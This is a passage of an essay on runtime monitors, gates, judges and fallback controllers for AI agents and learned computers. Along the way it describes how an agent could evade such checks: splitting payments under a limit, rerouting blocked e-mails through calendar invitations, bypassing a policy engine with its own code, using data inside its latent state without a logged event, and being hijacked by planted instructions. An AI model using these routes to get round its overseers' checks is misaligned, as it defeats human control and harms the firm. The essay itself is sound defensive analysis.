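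The guarantee holds only if the monitor can stop the program, sees every relevant step, and keeps its own memory where the program can't write to it. Somebody also has to find every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some may lie deep inside the system. On the office computer, for example, a calendar invitation can carry a message to a supplier, and so can a comment in a document that the supplier can open.

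Schneider's theorem doesn't cover enforcing rules by analysing a program before it runs. Compilers and theorem provers analyse a static representation of the program, such as its source code, and so can draw conclusions about all its possible runs. With proof-carrying code, for example, a program comes with a proof that it follows a policy. A machine checks the proof once, and the program then needs no monitor. Another technique edits the program so that a check runs just before each dangerous instruction.

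This second route is mostly unavailable for a learned computer. Its weights are also a static representation, so a prover could in principle analyse them, but it would have to cover every invoice the machine might see and every latent state it might reach, without functions or named variables to help divide the problem. An engineer also can't insert a check before the "send payment" instruction, because no such instruction exists. The firm therefore has to rely on watching the machine run, with all the limits that Schneider proved.

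### Monitors that hold actions back

A monitor can do more than stop a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied "edit automata", monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own. Such a monitor can let the program continue as if a series of actions had been accepted, but hold them all back until the series is complete and known to be legal, much as a database does with a transaction.

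This extra power lets an edit automaton enforce some policies that aren't safety properties. Suppose the firm requires the machine to close every batch of payments with an entry in the audit log. A batch without an entry breaks the rule, but the machine could still write the entry, so the violation is never final. A monitor that can only allow or stop actions must either release payments before the entry exists or refuse a batch that would have complied. An edit automaton holds the batch until the machine writes the entry, then releases the payments and the entry together.

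Ligatti and colleagues call the policies this method covers renewal properties. An endless run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings satisfy it. A legal run therefore keeps reaching points where the run so far satisfies the policy, and the monitor can then release the actions it is holding. Every safety property is also a renewal property.

The method fails when an action has to reach the outside world before the program can continue. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't hold back an e-mail until the reply arrives, because no reply will come until the e-mail is sent. Actions whose effect depends on their timing cause similar problems.

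A learned computer would probably also carry on as if a payment had gone through while the monitor was still holding it back, so $h_t$ would come to reflect a payment that had not happened. If the monitor later dropped the payment, the firm would have to restore an earlier latent state and lose everything the machine had taken in since, whereas a conventional database can undo the matching entries.

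A monitor cannot stop time, which also limits the policies it can enforce. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) separate controllable actions, which a monitor can prevent, from those it can only observe. Logins are controllable, but clock ticks are only observable. They compare two policies that are both safety properties. One forbids logins for three time units after a failure, and a monitor can enforce it by refusing logins until enough ticks have passed. The other requires the system to deliver within three time units of a request. If the deadline arrives without a delivery, the violating step is the clock tick, which the monitor cannot prevent. Basin and colleagues therefore adjust the definition so that a violation counts as preventable only if it happens at a controllable action.

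### Two payment rules

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) adapts the theory to gates in front of AI agents whose actions, like most payments, are irreversible. A gate enforces a policy in Ray's sense if it is both sound and transparent. It is sound if it never lets a forbidden trace (a series of actions) through, whatever the machine proposes, and transparent if it never blocks or alters an action in a trace that complies with the policy. Soundness alone would be trivial to achieve, since a gate could block everything.

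Ray's main theorem covers exact checks, in which the gate can establish every relevant fact without error. A gate can check amounts and account numbers exactly, but deciding whether an e-mail contains personal data usually requires a judge that can make mistakes. With exact checks, a gate can enforce a policy (other than one that forbids everything) if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate's rule language can recognise which beginnings of a trace still comply with the policy.

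If both conditions hold, the gate tracks the trace and refuses exactly those actions that would turn a good beginning into a bad one. To prove the converse, suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then for some forbidden series of actions, each beginning is also the beginning of a permitted series. At each step, the machine might be following a permitted series, so a transparent gate has to allow the next action. The gate ends up allowing the whole forbidden series, so it isn't sound. Ray shows that a gate can't avoid this limit by making random decisions or substituting other actions.

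A daily payment cap passes the test. Let $s_{k,w}$ be the total that the office computer has already paid to account $k$ on day $w$, and let $c$ be the cap. The gate allows a further payment $v$ if

$$s_{k,w} + v \le c$$

A check that caps total payments to a supplier at €20,000 allows payments of €8,000 and €7,000. It blocks a third payment of €6,000, which would bring the total to €21,000, but then allows one of €4,000 because blocked payments don't count towards the total. Later events can't change the fact that a payment broke the cap, so every violation happens at a definite point.

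The date must come from a clock the machine can't influence, because otherwise the machine could reset the daily cap by changing the date. The gate should also apply the cap to each bank account rather than each payee name, since "Müller GmbH" and "Mueller GmbH" would otherwise have separate caps. If a supplier has several accounts, the firm must decide whether they share a cap.

The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" fails the test. If the machine pays an invoice and no confirmation has arrived after an hour, a week or a year, the rule still isn't definitely broken, because a confirmation could come the next day. The gate may therefore block a payment that the supplier would have confirmed, or release money for one that is never confirmed.

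An edit automaton could enforce Ray's version of the rule in theory, by holding each payment until a confirmation arrives. This fails if the confirmation is the supplier's receipt, because the supplier issues it only after receiving the money. Enforcement also gets harder when each payment needs its own confirmation. Ligatti and colleagues describe a similar problem with a program that must eventually close every resource it opens. If the program always opens a new resource before closing the last one, at least one is always open, so a monitor that has to preserve the order of actions can never safely release any of them.

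In practice, the firm can look for a related rule that a gate is able to enforce:

| Rule | Enforceable by a gate? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment is eventually confirmed | No | The confirmation could always still come |
| Every payment is confirmed within three days | No | The gate can't stop the clock |
| No payment leaves before an employee has approved it | Yes | The violation happens at the payment, which the gate controls |
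| No new payment leaves while an older one has waited over three days for confirmation | Yes | The gate can refuse the new payment |

The last rule is probably the most useful substitute. It doesn't guarantee a confirmation, but it limits the damage if confirmations stop arriving. It resembles Basin and colleagues' ban on logins after a failure.

Ray also asks whether software can check a set of rules before the firm uses them. A basic test is whether the rules can ever block anything, since a typing error might set a cap that no payment could reach. No algorithm can determine this for every set of rules. If the rules may use two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero, they can imitate any computer program, so an algorithm that always gave the right answer would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

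The question becomes decidable in a simpler rule language, where counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. A counter's exact value then stops mattering once it passes the largest number in the rules, which leaves finitely many cases. The problem is in PSPACE, so the memory needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the rule set, though the running time may still be long. For caps on individual accounts, the analysis needs to follow only one account, however many the firm pays.

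This language can express daily caps and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. It can't express a cap that refunds can replenish, although that alone doesn't make the analysis impossible. These results apply only to analyzing rules in advance. While the machine runs, checking a payment against a cap takes one addition and one comparison.

### Policies that depend on the path

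Much of the recent writing about AI agents arrives at the same kind of gate from the side of company compliance. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe a policy as a function:

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

$A$ is the agent's identity, with its registered purpose and owner. $P_i$ is the partial path, the steps the agent has completed so far, and $s^*$ is the action it proposes next. $\Sigma$ is the state of the organisation, which covers facts that no single agent's path contains, such as which other agents have handled data from a confidential deal. The output is the probability that the proposed action would violate policy $j$. The function must be deterministic so that an auditor using the same inputs gets the same probability.

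One of their examples deals with leaks. Each data source has a sensitivity level, and when an agent proposes to send something outside the firm, the policy returns the highest level it has touched so far divided by the top of the scale. If salaries count as 3 out of 4, an e-mail to a supplier after the machine has read the salary file scores 0.75. Another policy raises the score with the length of the run, and gives 0.2 after 20 steps out of a permitted 100. A central policy engine combines the scores:

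$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

In this case, $v_i = 1 - 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.8$. The engine then allows the action, blocks it, or takes a milder measure such as asking a person. It doesn't have to reread the whole path each time, because most policies need only a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far.

Calling these numbers probabilities overstates what they are. The formula gives the chance of at least one violation only if the violations are independent, and a sensitivity level divided by 4 is a convention rather than a measured probability. Kaptein and colleagues list the calibration of risk as an open problem. The problem doesn't arise for rules with a yes-or-no answer, such as the payment cap, because their scores are all 0 or 1.

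The framework is most useful for showing what weaker methods leave out. A prompt such as "never send salary data to suppliers" makes a leak less likely, but if the machine proposes the e-mail anyway, perhaps because a supplier's message overrode the prompt, nothing stops it from being sent. Under the framework, a prompt is not a policy function because it changes which actions the machine tends to propose but doesn't evaluate them.

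Static permissions block some actions, but they normally depend only on the agent's identity and the type of action, not on what happened earlier. The office computer needs permission to read salaries and to send e-mail, and together these let it leak salaries. The €10,000 limit for payments without a second signature has the same weakness if the gate checks each payment separately, because the machine can split a €12,000 invoice into two payments of €6,000. A rule that adds up payments to the same account would catch this.

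Kaptein and colleagues also insist that the check must be compulsory, because an agent left to call the policy engine itself may fail to do so. They concede that an agent able to write and run code might get round even a compulsory check, for instance by writing a program that contacts the mail server directly. They propose a way of organising the problem but report no implementation or experiments, so they give no evidence that the approach works.

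*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a related system. It checks each tool call that an agent proposes against the trace so far. In the main example, an agent processing video from a moving car estimates the camera's motion and uses the estimate to pick out moving objects, but skips a required validation step in between. Each call is legal and the final output passes its format check, so only a rule about the order of steps reveals the fault.

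On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL caught 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 15.8 points higher than the best competing defence's. The final check is an exact logical test, so most of the errors presumably arise earlier, when the system translates written rules into formulas and raw tool calls into events. An enforceable policy can therefore still fail if the system mistranslates the rule or the action.

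### Actions that stay inside the latent state

All these results assume discrete actions with a definite type, and a boundary that the actions must cross. Language-model agents meet both conditions because they act through requests to ordinary software. Li and colleagues state that their system cannot detect behaviour that never appears as a tool call, such as a computation inside an opaque script.

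A fully learned computer would be in that position for much of its work. Zhuge and colleagues suggest moving functions from operating-system queues, device drivers and interface software into the dynamics of the latent state. Each move removes a point where an action could be checked before it takes effect.

A monitor enforcing Schneider's rule about file reads can miss a read inside a learned computer. On a conventional computer, opening the salary file requires a call to the operating system, which moves the monitor to its "file read" state. If the office computer keeps the salary file in $h_t$, it can use the contents without a call. The monitor, working as designed, then stays in its starting state and allows the next e-mail, and its log contains no record of the read. This is an inference from the design, since the existing prototypes hold no real salary files and send no e-mail, but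 it follows directly if the read produces no event.

Monitoring the generated screens would help only a little. A gate could run text recognition on them and treat an image of an open salary file as a file read. But it would miss any information the machine uses without displaying it, and it would record a false file read if the machine generated an image of a salary file that doesn't exist.

The firm could instead keep its confidential files on an ordinary server and make the machine request each one. Every read then crosses a boundary and leaves an event in the trace. This restores Schneider's rule but gives up some of the unification that Zhuge and colleagues want, and it protects only the files kept outside the machine. The next problem is what happens to a file's contents after the machine has read it.

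### Secrets in the latent state

Rules about information are harder to enforce than rules about actions, even for ordinary programs. Whether a message reveals a salary depends partly on whether the message would have been different if the salary had been different. A monitor observes only the run that happens, so by Schneider's argument it can't enforce an exact ban on information flow. It can only enforce a stricter rule that prevents the flow, such as "no send after a file read", which also blocks later messages unrelated to the file.

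Security engineers usually attach labels to data and let the labels travel with it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, an agent built on this principle. A confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read a piece of data. If the agent combines two pieces, only people who may read both may read the result. An integrity label records whether data comes from a trusted source, and combining trusted data with untrusted data gives an untrusted result.

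Software can't tell which parts of the input a language model used, so Costa and colleagues give each output the combined label of everything the model received. This is safe, but according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the label on an agent's context can quickly become too restrictive. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that more precise tracking is difficult because older tools follow exact values through memory, whereas a language model paraphrases, summarises and translates, and the model's logs alone rarely show what influenced a decision.

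FIDES avoids the problem by keeping restricted data away from the main model. When a tool returns a confidential document, the system stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool without seeing the contents. If the main model needs information from the document, a separate model with no access to tools reads it and answers in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer, for example, reveals at most one bit of information.

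With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a test suite in which planted instructions try to hijack an agent. Under the same strict enforcement, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic labelled agent when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1. Its guarantee covers only direct flows of data, so an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues rejected a stronger guarantee because it would essentially forbid an agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret.

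A learned computer would probably have to live with that stronger ban. Let $L$ stand for the label of a piece of data, and let $\sqcup$ combine two labels into the stricter label they require together. Applied to the machine's update function $F$, the cautious labelling rule gives

$$L(h_t) = L(h_{t-1}) \sqcup L(x_t) \sqcup L(u_t)$$

and everything that $G$ produces from $h_t$ carries the label $L(h_t)$. Combining labels can only make them stricter, so the label of the state never relaxes while the machine runs.

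Suppose Anna and Ben may see the salary file, Ben and Carla may see a supplier's contract, and Anna and Carla may see the board minutes. After the office computer has read the salaries and the contract, only Ben may receive anything it produces. Once it has also read the minutes, nobody may receive its output, so a sound rule would block all sending until the firm resets its state.

This is an inference from the update equation and the labelling rule, and no experiment on a learned computer has tested it. The rule is too cautious in most cases, because a salary the machine read on Monday will usually have no effect on Thursday's e-mail about printer paper, but the gate can't identify the exceptions. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model compares each outgoing message with the protected records that might have influenced it. The same check could run at the office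 computer's mail server, but it would replace a sound rule with a model that can make mistakes.

Integrity labels would cause even more trouble. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes their purpose as keeping untrusted data from gaining unauthorised influence over privileged actions. One FIDES policy allows a consequential action only if all the data that influenced it is trusted. Invoices come from outside the firm, so reading the first one would make the office computer's state untrusted, and the policy would block every payment after that. FIDES can require a message's recipient to be trusted while letting its text depend on untrusted data, because the two can have different sources and labels. A learned computer produces both from the same $h_t$, so they carry the same label.

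The firm could lift the restrictions by restoring a snapshot from before the machine read the secret, but the machine would lose whatever else it had learned since. Any file it had written to an outside disk after reading the secret would have to keep its strict label. Otherwise, the machine could read the secret again from that file without the restrictions applying.

A firm could also run two copies of the machine, keep confidential files from one of them, and let only that copy write to people outside. Its messages can't reveal a salary that never entered its state. The firm would have to pay for twice the computing and keep the two copies consistent, and the copy that writes to suppliers couldn't use confidential facts even when there was good reason to. For a firm that handles salaries, this may still be the most practical arrangement.

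### Treating the machine as untrusted

Whatever happens inside $h_t$, money leaves the firm only when a bank accepts a payment order. If the gate can check the payment itself, it doesn't need to trace how the machine arrived at it, and this is the best reply to the pessimism above. Several groups now design systems on the assumption that the intelligent part can't be trusted at all.

Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, apply the idea to device drivers, the programs that operate hardware such as disks. They assume that an AI writes the driver and may be malicious. The driver may only propose commands, and a fixed, handwritten mediator carries them out. Suppose the operating system asks to write data to block 100 of a disk, but the driver proposes writing it to block 200. Block 200 is a legal address, so an ordinary permission check would pass the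 command. The mediator rejects the command because it compares it with the operating system's original request.

The office computer's gate could do the same with invoices. The purchasing department would enter each order in a conventional database, and the gate would check each payment against the amount and supplier's account number recorded there, not against values supplied by the machine. If a fraudulent e-mail had led the machine to use a different account number for the supplier, the payment would fail the check. The rule requires no knowledge of $h_t$ and would work equally well if the machine had drifted.

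Hu and colleagues give six conditions for this kind of mediation. A single effect must be enough to identify the operation it belongs to. The mediator must have access to every input the rule depends on, and must be able to group effects into operations in the right order. Every effect must pass through the mediator. The possible outcomes must form a closed list, and anything that has to survive a crash must be requested explicitly.

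Some of these would be hard for a learned computer. If the machine pays by clicking on the bank's website, the gate receives only coordinates, and the same click can mean "pay" on one page and "cancel" on the next. The gate would have to work out what each page means, which is close to rebuilding the software it is checking. The firm would do better to give the machine a payment channel with separate fields for the account, amount and invoice number, and block its access to the website. The list of outcomes also needs care. If the connection fails halfway through, the bank may or may not have made the payment, and a gate that treats this as a refusal could let the machine pay twice.

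Hu and colleagues' position paper does not include an implementation. In *From Craft to Kernel*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system they built for language-model agents, called Arbiter-K. It treats the model as an unprivileged source of proposals. It turns each proposal into a typed instruction, and deterministic software decides whether to carry it out. In tests with planted malicious instructions, the built-in protections of two agent frameworks stopped fewer than 9% of unsafe operations, while Arbiter-K stopped 76% to 95%. On one of the frameworks, Arbiter-K wrongly blocked fewer than 6% of harmless operations.

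That is a large improvement, but a gate that misses even 5% of unsafe payments should not guard a bank account unsupervised. The result also comes from agents whose actions are all already structured text. It should carry over to payments and e-mails on the office computer if these leave through typed channels, but this is again an inference.

Even with a perfect gate, the machine could still do harm. Hu and colleagues note that an untrusted component can still choose the worst of the permitted actions, or do nothing. With a cap of €20,000 per account, the office computer could pay every supplier on the register €20,000 a day, so the firm would also want an overall cap and a check that payments match open orders. Screen output normally doesn't pass through a gate at all. If the machine displays a bank balance that doesn't exist, an employee may believe it and order the payment by telephone.

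## Uncertain judgments and fallback controllers

A gate can enforce a payment cap exactly, but "do not e-mail personal data" is harder to apply. The sentence "our colleague in payroll is off sick until May" names nobody, but the recipient may know who it is. A staff directory, by contrast, is full of names but may already be public. For such a rule, the gate has to consult a judge, a fallible classifier that is often a language model.

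The judge scores a proposed e-mail between 0 and 1, and the gate blocks the e-mail if the score reaches a threshold. A miss is a violation that scores below the threshold, and a false block is a permitted e-mail that reaches it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false blocks. Ray uses a narrower version of the rule, which forbids sending personal data to anyone not on an approved list. This is sensible because the gate can check exactly whether the recipient is on the list, and needs the judge only when they aren't.

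### Rare violations and false alarms

Suppose the office computer proposes 10,000 actions, of which 1 in 1,000 breaks the rule. The judge misses 5% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of permitted actions. The gate then stops an average of 9.5 of the 10 violations, but it also blocks about 200 of the 9,990 permitted actions. So although both error rates look low, only about one in 22 blocked actions is a violation.

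In general, if a share $q$ of actions are violations, $\beta$ is the miss rate and $\alpha$ is the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

$$\frac{q(1-\beta)}{q(1-\beta) + (1-q)\alpha}$$

If one action in ten broke the rule, 84% of the same judge's blocks would be correct. A firm can therefore learn little about how far to trust the blocks in daily use from a good result on a test set where half the examples are violations.

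The gate makes about 21 false blocks for each violation it stops, so it is still worth having if the average leak costs the firm more than 21 times as much as a wrongly blocked e-mail. That is probably true of leaked medical records, but probably not of an indiscreet remark about a colleague's holiday.

### The best trade-off the information allows

A firm might hope to do better with a cleverer threshold or a vote among several judges. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result in statistics from 1933, limits what this can achieve. Let $x$ be everything the gate knows about an action before deciding. Let $p_1(x)$ be the probability of seeing $x$ when the action is a violation, and $p_0(x)$ the probability when it is permitted. For any tolerated miss rate, the rule with the fewest false blocks is to block when

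$$\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} > k$$

where the miss rate determines $k$. (Cases exactly at the limit may need a coin toss.) Any other rule with the same miss rate must let through some cases with a high ratio and make up for them by blocking cases with a lower one. Each violation it catches there costs more false blocks. So no ensemble or wrapper that uses the same information can beat this rule.

Ray illustrates the trade-off with an artificial judge whose scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for permitted actions and on 2.5 for violations, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible results for that judge are:

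| Violations missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|
| 1% | 43% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 5% |

To reach the 5% and 2% of the example above, the two curves would have to be about 3.7 standard deviations apart.

More information can improve the trade-off if the judge is able to use it. Ray took 123 proposed actions and gave each judge two versions of each, with identical wording. In one version the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from untrusted text that a tool had returned. A judge that sees only the action can only guess which version lacks authorisation. With the source included, a model with 7 billion weights ranked the pairs correctly 97% of the time, one with 3 billion managed 56%, and one with half a billion stayed at 50%.

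This is a problem for a learned computer, because its gate can't determine which of the inputs mixed in $h_t$ led to a given e-mail. A probe that reads the latent state might supply some of that information.

### A guarantee that may require blocking everything

Ray also shows how to choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee. The firm collects $n$ examples of real violations and has the judge score them. It then picks a tolerated risk $\delta$ that at least one violation gets through in a series of $H$ actions, and sets the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, where

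$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{(n+1)\,\delta}{H} \right\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. If future violations resemble the collected ones, a new violation is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. It falls below the threshold with a probability of at most $k/(n+1)$, which is at most $\delta/H$. Adding this up over $H$ actions gives a total risk of at most $\delta$. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of examples, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

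With 99 examples, one action and a tolerated risk of 10%, the gate blocks everything that scores at least as high as the tenth-lowest example. For a week of 50 e-mails and a risk of 5%, the firm needs at least 999 examples. With fewer, $k$ is 0 and the procedure blocks every e-mail. The guarantee then holds only because the firm sends no e-mail, and Ray rightly calls it vacuous. The method is also very cautious when violations are rare, because the sum allows for all 50 e-mails being violations. Calibrating on whole weeks instead of single e-mails removes the factor $H$, but the recorded weeks then have to be typical of future ones.

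The assumption that future violations resemble past ones may not hold for a machine whose state keeps changing, because its e-mails after 1,000 tasks may read differently from those the firm collected. Deliberate attempts to deceive a judge also break this assumption. In Ray's tests, one such attempt clearly raised the miss rate of 8 out of 11 judges.

Ray had 23 real judges, including small open models, commercial models and a dedicated safety classifier, score the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo. Of the instructions, 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were goals that an attacker would plant. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. AUC is the probability that a judge gives a random violation a higher score than a random permitted item, so guessing gives 0.5. Larger models weren't consistently better, and none was significantly better than Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google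 with an AUC of 0.81. With only 35 violations, the test could easily have missed real differences.

The calibrated thresholds were mostly impractical. Ray calibrated on half of the items and tested on the other half, which left too few violations for a 5% target, so all 23 judges blocked everything. At a 10% target, Gemma missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted items. At a 20% target, it missed an estimated 14% of violations, with an upper bound of 26%, so the test could not confirm that it met the target.

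A well-built gate would probably perform better than these results suggest. The judges saw instructions without the context that often reveals an attack, and the panel predates the best current models. On a separate set of 60 hand-picked actions, a 7-billion-weight judge calibrated to 10% missed 6% of violations and blocked only 3% of permitted actions. Performance depends heavily on the kind of violation. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful content, caught 85% of the violations in the hand-picked set but only 54% of the planted goals from AgentDojo, with about 10% false blocks in both cases. A firm therefore has to test a judge on the firm's own rule and e-mails.

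### Why logs of unblocked runs mislead

Blocking one of the office computer's actions can change what it does next. If an e-mail fails to go out, the computer may try again with different wording or put the same data in a calendar invitation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for alternative paths by design after someone denies them permission. We would miss these changes if we tested a judge by running the computer without a gate for a month, labeling the violations in the log, and counting how many the judge would have caught.

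Ray proves that better statistics can't solve the problem. Two machines can behave identically until someone blocks them. After a block, one stops safely, while the other sometimes proposes a new violation and needs further blocking. Their unblocked logs and the judge's scores are the same, so no analysis of those logs can tell the machines apart. The firm has to observe how its machine responds to a block.

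If the firm knows how the machine responds, the gate can use that knowledge. In a small two-step model, Ray calculated how to keep the risk of a violation at 5% with the fewest false blocks. A gate that took its earlier blocks into account averaged 0.55 false blocks per run, compared with 0.86 for one that used only the current score and the time, and 1.14 for a single fixed threshold.

Ray then ran an actual agent, a 7-billion-parameter model, on AgentDojo, where it encountered planted instructions meant to hijack it. Each setting had 949 runs. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. A gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge cut this to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task success fell from 25% to 18%. A 7-billion-parameter judge with a higher threshold blocked 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks, which isn't a statistically significant improvement. In one group of tasks,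 no attack succeeded with or without a gate, but the stricter gate still reduced task success from 26% to 16%.

A further experiment ran the same 389 combinations of task and attack with and without the gate. 34 attacks succeeded only with the stricter gate off, and 5 succeeded only with it on. Ray takes those 5 as proof that blocking can steer an agent into a different attack. This is plausible, but some of the 5 may be chance, because successes without any gate also fell from 45 to 38 between the two experiments on the same tasks.

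The effect could be stronger in a learned computer, because an agent normally receives a message that its call failed, while the office computer may carry on as if the blocked e-mail had been sent. This is an inference, as nobody has put a gate on a learned computer and measured the result. Either way, the firm should test the gate in a sandbox with blocking switched on.

### Asking a person

The gate can hold an uncertain action and ask an employee about it instead of blocking it. This helps most when the employee has information the judge lacks, for example that the recipient is the colleague's own doctor. The Neyman-Pearson limit applies to a fixed body of information, and an employee can add to that information, though one who sees only what the judge saw may add little.

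Kaptein and colleagues describe human approval as one step that a policy can call for, rather than a separate form of governance. Somebody still has to decide when to ask, what to show the reviewer, and what the approval allows the machine to do next. They point out that the steps before a request may already include a violation, and that many agents can produce more requests than people can properly review. Ray's theory covers escalation only if the reviewer always returns a safe answer, and does not address whether real reviewers do.

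A request for approval often leaves out what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving AI agents and people's files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. It might show the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it.

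For a payment, the reviewer should see the payee, the amount, the matching order, anything unusual in the earlier steps, and whether the firm could get the money back. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing recoverability in the prompt, but warns that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier. This information should come from the firm's own records, because if the office computer writes the summary, the reviewer is checking one output of $h_t$ against another.

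Sometimes the reviewer should be able to do more than approve or refuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service for building agents that offers simple confirmation for straightforward actions and a second mode that lets the person change the details before the agent continues. It also notes that Anthropic and Perplexity both name approval fatigue, in which users get used to the prompts and stop reading them, as a core weakness.

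Even attentive reviewers approve many actions that go beyond an agent's task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested how people respond when an agent proposes such actions. Participants approved 40% of them in the human-in-the-loop condition, 46% in the automatic condition, and 67% when they had written their own permission rules beforehand. The last figure covers only actions for which those rules required the participant's approval, so it doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless. But among the first 94 participants whose results counted, the share of all overreach blocked was also 25 percentage points lower with the rules than in the human-in-the-loop condition.

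Asking more often can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires with every request, and argues that the safest rate of escalation lies below "escalate everything". It did not observe human reviewers, but the logic is easy to follow. Suppose a judge passes 9.5 of 10 violations to a reviewer who catches 90% of them, so the firm stops 8.6. A stricter threshold passes on 9.9, but also doubles the number of requests, and the reviewer's catch rate drops to 80%. Now the firm stops only 7.9. (These catch rates are invented.)

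In the earlier example, about 21 of every 22 flagged actions were harmless, so a reviewer who approved everything would be right 95% of the time and would rarely notice a problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. The firm could add to the queue a few fake payments that the gate would never release, and measure what share the reviewer catches. The paper also recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and not letting people review work they benefit from.

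According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure rather than trust, so they are poor evidence that a user wants the same decision every time. Because the office computer learns from demonstrations, a tired employee who clicks "approve" forty times might also teach it that such payments are fine. Under the run/update contract, an approval should apply to one action and change nothing else.

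### Backup controllers

An aircraft can't wait for somebody to answer a prompt, so engineers use a fallback controller, a simpler, verified one that takes over when the main controller leaves its permitted range. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues named in 1998 and Sha applied to aircraft in 2001. A high-performance controller normally flies the aircraft, and nobody has to prove it safe as long as the simple, well-understood one can always take over in time.

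Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Ray traces it to work from 2015 and 2018 and describes a shield as a gate in front of a learned policy. To build one, engineers first work out a set $W$ of safe states from which the system can always remain safe if it acts correctly. In state $s$, the shield allows action $a$ only if

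$$\text{every possible next state lies in } W$$

The shield has to look ahead because a rule violation can become unavoidable before it happens. Suppose a delivery robot has six units of battery left, uses one per move, and is five moves from its charger. If it moved one step farther away, it would have five units left and be six moves from the charger. The battery wouldn't be empty yet, but the robot couldn't get back, so the shield blocks the move.

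Suppose a firm has €95,000 in its bank account on Wednesday and owes €90,000 in wages on Friday, with no income due before then. A supplier payment of €8,000 would pass the caps and the second-signature rule, but a shield could block it because it would leave too little for the wages. The shield needs a model of the bank account but not of $h_t$, so it can be used with a learned computer. Ray notes that shielding requires software that can check the relevant state exactly and a finite model that can represent the surroundings. A shield can't be used to predict how a supplier will react to an e-mail.

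The Simplex idea is now a published aviation standard. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes run-time assurance for unmanned aircraft. It covers any "complex function", including machine learning, that hasn't gone through the usual aerospace checks. An input manager checks incoming data. A safety monitor watches the complex function, the aircraft or both, and a switch passes control to a recovery function when the monitor detects trouble. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that these components must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed.

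The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches its safe limit, so the standard separates the limit from a trigger threshold inside it. Suppose a drone must stay below 120 metres and is climbing at 5 metres per second. Detection and switching take 0.4 seconds, during which it climbs 2 metres. The recovery function then needs 2 seconds to slow the climb steadily to zero, which adds 5 metres. The trigger can be no higher than 113 metres, and a sensible designer would leave a further margin. A threshold set too low would interrupt safe flights, and ASTM asks designers to specify an acceptable rate of such false alarms.

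Protection exists only where both a monitor and a recovery function work. The standard expresses this as

$$D_{\mathrm{RTA}} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

where $D_{RF_i}$ is the set of conditions in which recovery function $i$ can keep the aircraft safe, and $D_{M_j}$ is the set in which monitor $j$ can detect misbehaviour. The aircraft may use the system only inside $D_{\mathrm{RTA}}$. Designers must also prevent harmful jolts when control changes hands, and should avoid "chattering", where control switches rapidly back and forth.

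ASTM's main example is a ground-collision system like the one on the US Air Force's F-16s. It lets the pilot fly until a crash is imminent, then has an autopilot pull the aircraft up, and returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The pilot is the unassured function. The system works without any information about what the pilot is thinking, which is encouraging for governing a machine whose latent state nobody can interpret. Designers can also change the unassured function after certification with less need for new approval, because the safety case depends mainly on the other components.

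### Runtime governance of a simulated robot

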